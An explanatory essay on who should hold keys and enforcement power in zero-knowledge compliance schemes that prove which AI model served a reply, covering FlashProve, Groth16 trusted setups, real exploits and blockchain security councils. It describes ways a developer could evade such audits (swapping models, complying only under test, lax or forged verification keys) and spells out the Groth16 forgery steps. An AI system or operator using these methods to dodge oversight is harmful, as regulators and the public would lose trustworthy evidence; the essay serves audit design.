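# Who should hold the keys and the enforcement power in a zero-knowledge compliance scheme for AI

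## What is a zero-knowledge compliance scheme, and which keys does it contain?

A zero-knowledge compliance scheme lets an AI developer prove to outsiders that a model meets a stated rule without showing them the model. The rule might be that a company may serve the public only models that a safety authority has approved. The proof is a computer file that anyone with the right program can check. People still have to write the rule, fix the data that proofs are checked against, vouch for whatever the proof does not cover, and decide what happens to a model that fails. As of November 2026 no government seems to run such a scheme for AI, so the evidence comes from research prototypes, proposals, and older systems that raised the same questions about keys.

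The idea is attractive because it might settle a conflict between regulators and developers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that laws such as the EU AI Act require evidence about how a model works, but opening up a model can reveal trade secrets or personal data. It also cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which car software behaved one way during an emissions audit and another way on the road. An AI company could cheat more crudely by submitting one model for testing and serving another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, lists companies lying about which model they are running as one of the threats to plan for. It also points out that existing legal thresholds depend on the computing power used in training and do not cover what a company runs afterwards.

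### Proofs, commitments and signatures

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. In the usual classroom example, Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ without telling him which is which. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then brings them out again and asks Ana whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she gets it right every time. If they were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

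Ana is the prover, who makes the proof, and Ben is the verifier, who checks it. The property that protects Ben is called soundness, which means that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability.

For a language model the statement is much longer but has the same shape. In the general form that Scaramuzza and colleagues give, the prover shows that she knows some secret $w$ for which $C(x,w)=y$. Here $x$ and $y$ are public, and $C$ is a calculation that someone has rewritten as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with remainders taken after division by a large prime. Let $x$ be a user's prompt, $y$ the reply, and $w$ the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and which determine how it responds. The statement for a compliance scheme is then roughly this: the prover knows weights $w$ and a random number $r$ such that

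$$\mathrm{Com}(w,r)=c \quad\text{and}\quad F(w,x)=y.$$

$F$ is the model's architecture, the recipe by which weights and text combine to give a reply. In the other half of the statement, $c$ is a commitment, a short published fingerprint that binds a developer to one set of weights without revealing them. It is binding because the developer cannot, in practice, find a different set of weights with the same fingerprint. The random number $r$ keeps outsiders from learning anything about the weights from $c$. If the developer retrains the model, even slightly, the new weights don't match the old fingerprint, and proofs checked against it fail.

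Neural networks also contain steps other than addition and multiplication. One common step replaces every negative number with zero. Proof systems handle these steps with a table of permitted pairs of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that each one matches an entry in the table.

Ana and Ben had to be in the same room. Modern systems avoid that by having the prover derive the verifier's random challenges from a hash function, a scrambling procedure whose output the prover can't steer. The result is a self-contained file. This affects who holds power, because once the file is public, a regulator, a rival company and a newspaper can all check it without the developer's cooperation. If the file is also short and quick to check compared with the original calculation, the system is a zkSNARK.

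The verifier's program checks a proof using a verification key, which is normally public and specifies exactly which statement the proof is about. The prover creates the proof using a matching proving key. In some proof systems, such as Groth16, whoever creates this pair of keys uses secret random values, called the setup secret, and anyone who keeps those values can forge proofs. Other systems have no setup secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents one such system for AI models.

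A calculation cannot settle which rule should apply, so an authority has to decide. It sets out its decision in a manifest, a machine-readable statement of the model covered, the rule to prove, the verification key to use, the period of validity and the consequence of failure, and signs it with a secret manifest-signing key. According to the blog post *verifiable ai inference* (2026), a signature on a model's output shows only that a trusted party vouches for it, much as a software publisher vouches for its code, whereas a proof lets anyone check the computation without trusting the service that ran it. A compliance scheme uses proofs for what the developer did and signatures for what the authority decided, so it still depends on trust in the authority, however good the proofs become.

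### An invented scheme

Suppose that a developer, Northfield, has a language model called N-4, and that the law in its country lets companies serve only approved models to the public. The manifest for N-4 might look like this:

```
model:             N-4, fingerprint 7c1e...a9
rule:              every public reply comes from the model above
verification key:  vk-0031
valid:             1 January to 30 June
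on failure:        explanation within 24 hours, suspension after 7 days
signature:         (the authority's)
```

The scheme then runs as follows.

1. Northfield puts the weights of N-4 through a commitment program and publishes the fingerprint.
2. The authority tests N-4, or pays evaluators to test it, and satisfies itself that the fingerprint belongs to the weights they tested.
3. The authority approves the model, then signs and publishes the manifest.
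4. Northfield serves N-4. It enters a hash of every prompt and reply in a log, and each hour it publishes one digest of the whole log, so that it can't alter the entries later.
5. A verifier picks entries at random from the closed log. For each one Northfield hands over the prompt and the reply, with a proof that the committed model produced that reply.
6. The verifier's program checks the authority's signature and the dates on the manifest, then checks each proof against the verification key that the manifest names.
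7. If a proof fails or never arrives, the verifier reports this to an enforcer, who applies the consequence in the manifest. The enforcer could be an agency or court that issues an order. It could also hold an enforcement key, a secret key that can grant, withhold or revoke N-4's permission to run.

The log has to close before the verifier picks which replies Northfield must prove. If Northfield knew the selection in advance, it could use N-4 for those replies and something else for the rest. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a similar published design, IMMACULATE, in which randomly sampled replies carry full proofs and a chain of hashes binds the remaining traffic.

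Sampling is more likely to catch frequent cheating than rare cheating. If Northfield secretly sends a fraction $f$ of its traffic to an unapproved model and the verifier samples $n$ replies, the chance of catching at least one reply from that model is $1-(1-f)^n$. With 300 samples, the chance is about 95% if one reply in a hundred comes from the unapproved model, but about 3% if one in ten thousand does. A modest audit would therefore expose a company that swaps models on a large scale to save money, but would probably miss one that keeps an unapproved model for a single favoured customer.

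This version also reduces users' privacy, because the verifier reads the sampled conversations even though the weights stay hidden. Ansari notes that privacy objections to monitoring are stronger for individual queries than for training runs, and that seems to apply here. The verifier could send its own test prompts instead, but then the audit would cover only the verifier's traffic, and a developer that learned to recognise those prompts could comply only when tested, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

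The proofs cover only what Northfield puts in the log. To learn about machines that never report anything, the authority would need other evidence. One candidate is attestation, in which a hardware device produces a statement about which software it is running and signs it with a key inside the device.

### The keys

The scheme therefore involves six keys or secrets, though a real one might do without some of them.

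| Key or secret | Is it secret? | What its holder can do | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup secret | Yes, and its creators should destroy it after use. Many newer proof systems have none. | Create the proving and verification keys. A holder who keeps it can forge proofs. | Forge proofs of false statements that pass every check. |
| Proving key | Normally no. | Make proofs, given the model's weights as well. | Nothing useful without the weights. |
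| Verification key | No. | Check proofs. | Nothing by copying it. Someone who substitutes a different key can make checkers accept proofs of a weaker statement, or reject honest ones. |
| Manifest-signing key | Yes. | Make a manifest official, and so decide which models, rules, verification keys and consequences count. | Approve a dangerous model, strike a rival's model off the list, or change the verification key. |
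| Hardware attestation key | Yes. It should never leave the device. | Sign statements about the software that the device is running. | Sign false statements, for instance that a machine runs approved software when it does not. |
| Enforcement key | Yes. | Grant, withhold or revoke a model's permission to run. | Shut down a model that complies, or keep a banned one running. |

Northfield has its own secrets, the model weights and the random number used in the commitment, but they give it no authority over anyone else.

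Unlike the other keys in the table, the verification key doesn't need protection from theft, the usual worry about keys, because Northfield's competitors already have a copy. Asking who should "hold" it is therefore slightly misleading. The important questions are who sets it, who may replace it, and who acts on the results.

Suppose someone with access to the manifest-signing key replaces vk-0031 with a key for the looser statement that *some* model of the right architecture produced the reply, with no mention of the fingerprint. Northfield could then serve any weights it likes within that architecture, and its proofs would still be valid and pass every check. Or suppose the replacement key describes a slightly different architecture. Every honest proof would then fail, and if the enforcer acts automatically, N-4 would go off the market without having broken any rule. Neither case requires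 forging a proof or breaking any cryptography, because soundness guarantees only that the statement behind the key is true, and someone with access to the manifest-signing key can change that statement.

### What developers can prove today

The best public evidence on whether step 5 is practical comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 2 November 2026, its Frontier Red Team and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype zkSNARK for what they call provable inference ("inference" means running a trained model). The system lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026).

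Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, or weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion parameters. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the prover's work grows with those 17 billion parameters, not the full 400 billion, which largely explains the speed. On a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together, and about 17 when it handles one at a time.

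The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, several thousand times as much as the text. Checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, and 21 seconds on a single thread. The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the provider has to repeat this preparation after about 16 million requests. If each repeat gives a new fingerprint, as fresh randomness normally would, somebody also has to update the manifest each time.

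Making the proofs takes the most computation, and no company is going to do it for every reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* puts the overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving across runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. The baseline was vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, specifies that the comparison is with prompt processing, which takes less computation than generating text, so the multiple might be lower for text generation.

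Northfield doesn't have to prove every reply. For the audit of 300 replies, at 1,024 tokens each, one H100 running at FlashProve's measured speed would make all the proofs in under fifty minutes, assuming N-4 is about the size of Maverick. The verifier would download 5.6 gigabytes and could check all the proofs in an hour and three quarters on one processor thread. If Northfield instead proved one reply in every thousand, all year round, its GPU bill would rise by about 7 to 9%.

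These figures are very new. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, a slightly older paper from February 2026, treats zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models, which was reasonable given the systems available at the time. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Maverick model, according to Infobae's report on Anthropic's technical paper. FlashProve would need about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times faster if the hardware is comparable. Proving a sample of a busy service's output is therefore no longer infeasible, although proving all of it still is.

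noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers the August 2026 launch of Attestable, a company that offers another fast system besides FlashProve. Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, also on one H100, and a window of about 16,000 tokens. On paper that window is a large advantage. But Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results and has released nothing that an outsider could re-run. Anthropic also measured its own numbers, but its code is public, so anyone with an H100 and enough memory can try to reproduce them.

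### The limits of the prototype

Proving speed is probably no longer the main obstacle to a compliance scheme. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, perhaps 750 words for the prompt and reply together. Many real conversations and nearly all agent work run far longer. It works only for mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the architecture, so a developer that regards its architecture as a trade secret would have to disclose it. Infobae also mentions that someone who measures how long each proof takes to make might learn something about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of scope.

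The most awkward limit is that the proof covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring next token. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers (the computer's version of decimals) and often pick tokens partly at random. The two versions don't always pick the same token. Ticong reports a test on 192 replies from conventional floating-point inference, in which none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. So if Northfield served N-4 in the usual way and the verifier required exact matches, Northfield might well fail every long enough check even if it were honest.

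Northfield could avoid this problem by serving the integer version, without choosing tokens at random, and accepting any effect on its product. Or the verifier could allow some deviation from the top-scoring tokens. FlashProve has an option like this, but it gives a narrower assurance, and a close variant of the approved model, such as a lightly retrained copy, would presumably be more likely to pass. Somebody has to choose how much deviation to allow, and that choice determines which developers fail.

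The team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and to write a slow reference verifier. The fast, everyday verifier is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, and that a person has to read the Lean statements to check. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the company calling the work "intermediate progress". The public code is an unmaintained research artifact, according to Ticong, and Anthropic has announced no plan to build it into its commercial services.

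### What regulators could do with it

Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules that would limit how fast companies advance AI capabilities. Constantin connects this with a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "pace the frontier". The coverage describes two uses for regulators. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* describes a regulator that, without seeing a company's weights or hardware, demands proof that the company serves only approved models, which is the rule in Northfield's manifest. Razzaq lists the other use, confirming that chips are serving users, presumably because a chip that is serving users is not training a more capable model.

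The first of these follows quite directly from what FlashProve proves, but the second needs more. FlashProve makes its proofs in batches after the fact, and each proof shows that certain weights turn a certain prompt into a certain reply, but not which chip did the calculation or when. To show what a data centre did on a given day, a regulator would also need an inventory of the chips and some account of what they ran and when, and the proofs could supply only part of that account.

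According to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running would help safety work because an auditor could tell whether it is the version that third parties evaluated or a modified one to which their results no longer apply. The report calls such proof technically tractable and commercially useful.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover more than identity. Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework that organises these proofs for audits across a model's life, from data preparation and evaluation after training to responses in deployment and monitoring. Their worked example is a financial risk model, and they tested the framework on small models for tabular data and a compact image network, all far smaller than Maverick. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs make most sense for audits on demand, and that methods that need less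 computation may be enough elsewhere. The proof serves as evidence for an auditor, who judges whether the company meets its legal obligations.

A proof of which model answered also does not prove that the model is safe. If the authority's tests missed a dangerous ability in N-4, Northfield's proofs would still verify. A developer could in principle prove that the committed model got a certain score on a certain safety test, but people would still have to judge whether the test measures the right thing. The weights also do not determine everything a model can do. Ansari observes that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once a company connects it to tools and gives it a lasting memory. Northfield could do both with N-4 without changing its weights or its fingerprint.

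## Who should create the verification key, and who may replace it?

The people who create the verification key could cheat everyone who later relies on it. The risk is greater if the proof system has a setup secret, because everyone then has to trust that no copy of the secret survives. If there is no setup secret, anyone can check the key by recomputing it from public information.

### How a trusted setup works

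Groth16 is the best-known system with a setup secret. It remains popular because its proofs are only 128 bytes long and quick to check. Groth16 expresses a statement as a circuit, which is a series of additions and multiplications. Each circuit needs its own pair of keys, created in a step called a trusted setup.

The company zkSecurity, which audits zero-knowledge systems, explains the check in a blog post. According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, the verification key contains four special values, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and a proof contains three more, $A$, $B$ and $C$. Each value is a point on an elliptic curve and stands for a hidden number. Anyone can see the point and multiply it by a number of their own, but nobody can feasibly work out the hidden number. The verifier calculates one further point, $V$, from the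 public inputs, which for Northfield would be the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply. If small letters stand for the hidden numbers, the verifier checks that

$$ab=\alpha\beta+v\gamma+c\delta.$$

With an operation called a pairing, a verifier can test this equation without learning any of the numbers in it. Northfield can satisfy the equation because it knows the weights of N-4. Someone without the right weights would have to find a suitable $c$ another way, and that normally fails because it requires dividing by $\delta$, which nobody knows.

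Now suppose a forger does know the ratio $\gamma/\delta$. She copies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the public key and uses them as $A$ and $B$, so that $ab=\alpha\beta$. That leaves $v\gamma+c\delta=0$, which she solves by multiplying the point $V$ by $-\gamma/\delta$ and using the result as $C$. The proof passes whatever the public inputs are, so a forger who works for Northfield can "prove" that N-4 gave any reply to any prompt.

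A forged proof with two values copied from the key would look odd to anyone who examined it. But a forger who holds the setup secret can mix random numbers into $A$ and $B$ and adjust $C$ to match, which makes the forgery indistinguishable from an honest proof. Better engineering can't remove this weakness, because the privacy of the weights depends on it. A Groth16 proof reveals nothing about the weights because someone with the setup secret could have made the same proof without them.

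The usual safeguard is a ceremony, in which several people create the secret together and none of them ever has all of it. The first phase produces values that many circuits can share, and the second produces the keys for one circuit. In the software that most projects use, the second phase starts with $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set to the same placeholder. The first contributor multiplies $\delta$ by a random number of her own, deletes that number and passes the result to the next contributor, who does the same. After six contributors,

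$$\delta=d_1d_2d_3d_4d_5d_6\,\gamma.$$

A forger needs all six numbers to learn the ratio, so if even one contributor deleted hers, nobody can recover it. The first phase has its own secrets and also needs at least one honest contributor. A sceptic can therefore take part in both phases. Once she has deleted her own numbers and checked that the final keys include her contributions, she doesn't have to trust the other contributors.

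Suppose that each of the six contributors is corrupt with probability one half. Forgery is possible only if all six are corrupt, so the chance is $(1/2)^6$, or 1 in 64. This calculation assumes that the contributors are corrupt independently of one another. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the organiser gave everybody software that secretly sends him their random numbers, the risk rises to about 11%, and it would stay above 10% even with six thousand contributors.

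L2BEAT, a research group that rates projects built on the Ethereum blockchain, grades ceremonies largely on whether outsiders can rule out that sort of common cause. Its *The trusted setups framework for ZK Catalog* requires a published record of every contribution, open-source software for contributors, a public invitation to join, and a public identifier for each participant, since otherwise the organiser could have made all the contributions himself. A ceremony also needs at least 30 contributions for the middle grade and 150 for the top one, though L2BEAT admits that these numbers are somewhat arbitrary. If each of 30 contributors independently had a 50% chance of being compromised, the chance that all of them were would be about one in a billion, so the other conditions probably matter more than the count.

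L2BEAT's early grades depended heavily on the record of each ceremony. SP1's Groth16 ceremony received the lowest grade because the organisers ran it in private with too few contributions. The Aleo project's ceremony had 106 participants but at first received the same grade because L2BEAT couldn't find the transcript. Another forum member then found it.

A ceremony for AI would need contributors who have no models of their own to prove compliant and don't answer to the authority, such as university researchers, journalists and foreign regulators. Northfield has an obvious motive to forge proofs, and its competitors would gain from the same secret if they use the same circuit for their own models. The authority could also have a motive, for instance to clear a company that the government favours.

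They would also have to come back for every new circuit and every new version of a circuit, because Groth16 needs a new second phase for each. Changing the architecture or the deviation that the check allows would therefore require a new ceremony. Retraining N-4 would not, because the weights are an input to the circuit and the manifest can list a new fingerprint. If a few developers each released several architectures a year, the organisers would soon be tempted to run the ceremonies less carefully.

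### Systems with no setup secret

The simplest way to avoid having to protect a secret is to use a proof system that doesn't need one. *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, a CRYPTO 2019 paper, presented such a system with working code, called libSTARK. Systems in this family, known as STARKs, use only public randomness. A fixed calculation derives their verification data from the circuit, so anyone who starts from the same source code gets the same result, and nobody gains an advantage by creating the data. Users still have to trust the hash function and the software.

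Proof systems that avoid a trusted setup produce larger proofs, which matters a great deal on a blockchain, where thousands of computers repeat every check. L2BEAT notes that almost every proof system in use on Ethereum has a trusted setup for this reason. Even most systems based on STARKs wrap their final proof in a small Groth16-style proof, which brings back the setup secret. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), a non-profit organisation that supports Ethereum's development, wants to end this for the main network and has asked developers for proofs of less than 300 kibibytes that do not rely on wrappers with a trusted setup.

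A regulator has much less reason to accept a setup secret, because it checks a few hundred sampled proofs on its own computers and can handle large ones. FlashProve's proofs are 19 megabytes, about sixty times the Ethereum Foundation's limit but still manageable for an audit. Their size suggests that FlashProve has no setup secret. So does the involvement of StarkWare, since Help Net Security lists the company, which is known for STARKs, among Anthropic's collaborators. ENTER.CO calls FlashProve a zkSNARK, but that term covers systems with and without a secret, so an authority that wanted to adopt FlashProve should first confirm in the protocol specification that it has none.

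Some choices remain even after the secret is removed. Cryptographers measure soundness in bits. At 128 bits, a forger needs about $2^{128}$ steps of work. The Ethereum Foundation wants 128 bits in the long run but accepts 100 for the first months, which makes forgery roughly 270 million times easier, though still far beyond any existing computer. Some of these estimates rest on unproven mathematical conjectures. Whoever sets the verification key decides how many bits to require and which conjectures to rely on, usually without the public noticing.

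### Proofs that only one party can check

We have assumed so far that anyone can check a proof. Some designs produce proofs that convince only a designated verifier, who holds a secret verification key. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) includes Groth16 proofs of this type in a scheme for checking that AI agents run the models they declare. A developer might like this arrangement because evidence about its systems, even if leaked, would be useless to anyone but the regulator.

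A designated verifier can usually make such proofs himself, so he can't use them to convince anyone else. The game with the two balls has the same property. Ben is convinced because he knows he chose his swaps at random. If he writes down twenty swaps and Ana's twenty correct answers and shows the list to a friend, the friend learns nothing, because Ben could have written the same list without meeting Ana.

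A file can work the same way. Suppose Northfield proves that either N-4 produced this reply or the maker of the proof knows the authority's secret key. The authority knows that Northfield doesn't have its key, so it concludes that N-4 produced the reply. A judge can't conclude this, because the authority could have used its key to make an identical file.

This would weaken everyone's position in a dispute. The authority could fabricate a complete set of passing proofs to protect Northfield. If it wanted to get rid of Northfield, it could report that the proofs had failed, and Northfield would have nothing that a court or a rival could check. Northfield could offer to make new proofs with the judge as the designated verifier, but only if it still had the weights and the log. A thief who stole the secret verification key could also forge proofs and submit them to the authority, so that key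 would need guarding too.

Proofs for a designated verifier might suit a confidential conversation between a company and an evaluator. Publicly checkable proofs are much better for anything that can lead to a restriction, and they already hide the weights. If the sampled conversations are sensitive, the public statement can contain fingerprints of the prompt and reply instead of the text, which Northfield can show only to the verifier.

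### What has gone wrong so far

Developers have generated keys wrongly in practice, sometimes through very simple errors. Veil was a service on Base, a network connected to Ethereum, where users deposited 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) and later withdrew it by proving that they had made a deposit, without showing which one. Its developers ran the first phase of the Groth16 setup but skipped the contributions in the second. As a result, $\delta$ still had its placeholder value, equal to $\gamma$, and their ratio, which a ceremony is supposed to hide, was 1.

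In February 2026 a thief used the forgery above to empty the pool of 2.9 ether. The thief copied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the public key, flipped the sign of $V$, and repeated this for 29 invented deposits in a single transaction. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* puts the loss at about $5,000 and calls the theft the first known malicious exploit of a live zero-knowledge protocol.

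Within days, people found the same mistake in Foom, a lottery that held far more money. Friendly hackers drained more than 99.9% of the tokens before a thief could. zkSecurity, one of whose staff took part, describes this as a rescue, though some news sites reported it as a second theft. zkSecurity values the rescued tokens at roughly $1.4 to 1.5 million. Rekt News, which covers cryptocurrency hacks, reports that one of the hackers legitimately kept $320,000 and that the key had been broken from the first day. Foom had offered a reward for finding bugs since June 2025, and all that time the fault was visible in a public file, where two values that should have differed were the same.

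Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides the details of payments, had a more serious problem. In 2019 it disclosed that a flaw in its published parameters would have let someone create counterfeit coins. According to zkSecurity, nobody knows whether anyone did. A compliance scheme would be closer to Zcash than to Veil. Veil's users could see that their money was gone, but no missing money would reveal a forged proof about N-4, which would sit in the regulator's files among the genuine ones.

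Circuits can be wrong even when the setup goes well. In 2019 someone found a bug in a widely used library that could have let an attacker drain Tornado Cash, a service similar to Veil. The programmer had written `=` where the language needed `<==`, so the program calculated a value but never required the proof to contain the right one. In an AI scheme, the same mistake in the line that compares the weights with the fingerprint would let Northfield serve any model it liked.

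zkSecurity draws an uncomfortable lesson about its own trade. Auditors often review the code of a circuit and never see the scripts that create and install the keys, so the company could have audited Veil and missed the fault. It now intends to insist on seeing them. A regulator should do the same and have someone examine the exact key that the manifest names, as well as the design behind it.

### Certifying the verifier program

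Even a correct key is useless if the program that reads it is faulty. Anthropic won't vouch that FlashProve's running code matches its soundness theorem, so a certifier who relied on the theorem alone might be certifying a different program from the one on the regulator's computer.

Somebody therefore has to do three jobs that the theorem doesn't cover. The first is to read the formal statements and decide whether they express the legal rule. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether "the committed model" in those definitions means what the law means by N-4. The code comes with an interactive visualiser to help people read the statements, according to Help Net Security. The second job is to test the fast C++ verifier against the slow Lean one with malformed proofs, because an attacker would look for a case that the existing tests don't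 cover. Third, the certifier has to publish a fingerprint of the exact program it approved, so that nobody can quietly install another.

The slow verifier would be useful in disputes. An authority could use the C++ program for everyday audits and run any contested proof through the Lean one before it restricts a model. Northfield would then never lose its licence because of a bug in the fast program. The fast program could still accept a forged proof that the Lean one would reject, so the authority should also recheck a random sample of the proofs that passed.

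Help Net Security reports that the prover, the program that makes the proofs, has no formal guarantees. This is more of a risk to Northfield than to the public. A faulty prover can make honest proofs fail or leak information about Northfield's weights, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement. It makes sense for the developer to audit the prover to protect its own secrets, and for the authority to certify the verifier on everyone else's behalf. The certifier should not be Northfield, and probably should not be Anthropic if Anthropic's own models are subject to the rule.

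### How blockchain networks replace their keys

Keys, circuits and verifiers all have bugs, so somebody needs the power to replace them. When zkSecurity found a soundness flaw in a proof program on the Solana blockchain in June 2025, the developers paused the faulty parts and disabled them. But whoever holds this power can also replace a sound key with a lax one. Rollup operators have the most experience with this problem.

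A rollup is a separate ledger that handles transactions in bulk and reports the results to Ethereum. Some rollups attach a zero-knowledge proof that every new balance follows from valid transactions, and a program on Ethereum checks the proof against a verification key before releasing any money. If the key is bad, a thief could take all the money. Most rollups therefore have a security council, a group of people and companies who can jointly replace the program and the key.

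L2BEAT rates rollups in three stages. At Stage 0 a few people have full control, at Stage 2 the code does, and Stage 1 lies in between. The current Stage 1 rules, in *The Stages Framework*, require a council of at least eight members, at least 75% of whom must agree before it acts. If one company controls several seats, L2BEAT counts them as one. Members should be diverse, possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, and the public must know their names or pseudonyms. Anyone other than the council who wants to change the code must first give users at least seven days to withdraw their money.

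The documentation for Base, the rollup that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs, also lists the condition that people outside the main operator must hold enough seats to block a decision. On a council of eight, a change needs six signatures, so any three members can block it, and at least three must be outsiders. The operator therefore can't install a lax key without an outsider's signature.

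Stage 2 restricts the council much further. Users get at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted change, and the council may act immediately only when the system itself has detected an error. L2BEAT gives the example of Polygon zkEVM, which goes into emergency mode if someone submits two valid proofs that give different results for the same transactions. The two results can't both be correct, so anyone can tell that the proof system is broken without having to trust the council.

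L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems* (February 2026) bars Stage 1 rollups from relying on a setup ceremony with the lowest grade. It also requires them to publish their verifier's source code, with instructions that let anyone regenerate the installed program and its verification keys. Three rollups, Facet V1, Zircuit and Loopring, relied on setups that didn't qualify, and Lighter had not published the source code of one of its verifiers. Veil is not a rollup, but its key would have failed these rules because nobody had contributed to the second phase of its setup ceremony.

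In April 2026, Arbitrum's security council used a power meant for dealing with faults in its rollup, Arbitrum One, to seize funds from an attack on a separate project, KelpDAO. The thief had moved the funds onto the rollup. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced one of the rollup's programs on Ethereum with a version that had an extra function, used that function to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's reach, and restored the original program, all in a single action. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's wider governance can release the money. A council with the same power over a verification key could install a lax key, accept a false proof and restore the old key before anyone could object.

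L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* (April 2026) treats a council with instant powers as a more likely threat than an attack by a majority of the computers that run Ethereum, but accepts such a council at Stage 1. Buterin (2025), a co-founder of Ethereum, points out in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* that council members may fail together, because they could collude or fall victim to the same pressure or the same hack. He still thinks councils have their place. In his model, people should keep strong control while the proof system is unreliable and give it up as the system improves, and the worst choice is to hand full control to code that is still full of bugs.

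L2BEAT has also debated whether a rollup should remain safe if its council disappears. Its December 2025 proposal, *Stage 1 requirements update*, criticises rollups that give the council routine work. Starknet, for instance, relies on a minority of its council to generate proofs if the normal operator fails, although it is unclear whether they could do so in time. One respondent objected that such a strict test belongs at Stage 2. The discussion also produced a useful suggestion that if a small group can stop the system, the pause should expire automatically so that the group can't keep it shut down indefinitely.

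### How much of this a regulator could copy

The outside members, published names and reproducible keys would carry over to an AI authority almost unchanged, but the delays would not. A rollup announces a change in advance so that users who dislike it can withdraw their money. The public would have no similar way out if the authority announced a laxer key for N-4, because a dangerous model can harm people who have never used it. A delay would therefore help only if someone could use the time to stop the change. The law would have to specify who may object, to which court or council, and whether an objection suspends the change.

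On the other hand, a regulator has less need than a rollup to replace a faulty key instantly. A rollup with a faulty key can lose all its money in one transaction, as Veil did. Northfield's log is closed and its weights are committed, so if the authority discovers a fault in vk-0031, it can stop accepting proofs under that key, spend a few weeks making a new one, and then have Northfield produce new proofs for a sample of replies from the whole period. Any proof that Northfield forged under the old key would be useless under the new one. The authority would only have to require Northfield to keep the log, the old weights and the random number behind the fingerprint.

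This suggests separating the power to suspend a key from the power to replace it. A small technical team could suspend a key within hours, but the suspension would lapse after, say, 30 days unless a larger body confirmed it. Replacing the key would require that body's approval, a published reason, source code from which anyone can regenerate the new key, and a waiting period. While a key is suspended, Northfield should be able to keep serving N-4 and prove its replies later, so that the technical team can't take a company off the market by declaring a bug.

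The test for contradictory proofs would also partly work for AI. In FlashProve's strict mode, every token must be the highest-scoring one, so apart from ties, a model has exactly one correct reply to any prompt. If anybody produces valid proofs of two different replies to the same prompt from the same fingerprint, the key or the verifier is faulty. A rival could expose the lax key in the earlier example, which accepts any weights of the right architecture, just by running the architecture with random weights and showing that the resulting proof passes. The test would not catch a circuit with a hidden exception for one set of weights that only Northfield has. To find that, someone has to read the source code and regenerate the key from it. The test also stops working if the authority allows deviations from the top-scoring token, because then several replies can be valid.

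A draft standard for Ethereum comes closer to regulation than the rollups do. Its users would prove that they comply with anti-money-laundering rules without revealing their transactions. Administrators register the keys of approved signers and set the weights that turn screening results into a risk score, so they still decide much of what "compliant" means, even though the draft describes the system as needing no trusted third party. One safeguard is worth copying. Each change to the weights adds an entry to a public history, and each record identifies the configuration behind it. An AI authority could keep its verification keys the same way, so that years later a court could see which key was in force on a given day, even if a council had only briefly swapped in a lax one.

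*Native proof verification*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, offers an alternative to a council for the verifier program. It would let the separate teams that write Ethereum's software fix faulty proof checkers through their ordinary updates. The equivalent for AI would be for the regulator, a university and a newspaper each to run a verifier written by a different team. A bug in one would show up as a disagreement with the others, and no single group could change them all. This works for programs that check the same statement, but somebody still has to decide what that statement is.

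Finding suitable council members may be harder for a government than for a rollup, which can appoint anyone it likes. L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026) reports that ZKsync, a rollup that uses zero-knowledge proofs, cut its council from twelve signers to eight, L2BEAT's minimum, in May 2026 and moved towards admitting only organisations, partly because the banks that build on it preferred that. Each signer gets $3,000 a month. A national authority usually can't hand its legal powers to foreign companies or to people whom no court can hold to account. It could, however, have officials propose new keys and give outsiders only the right to block them, which is the role that the rule about outside members gives them in a rollup.

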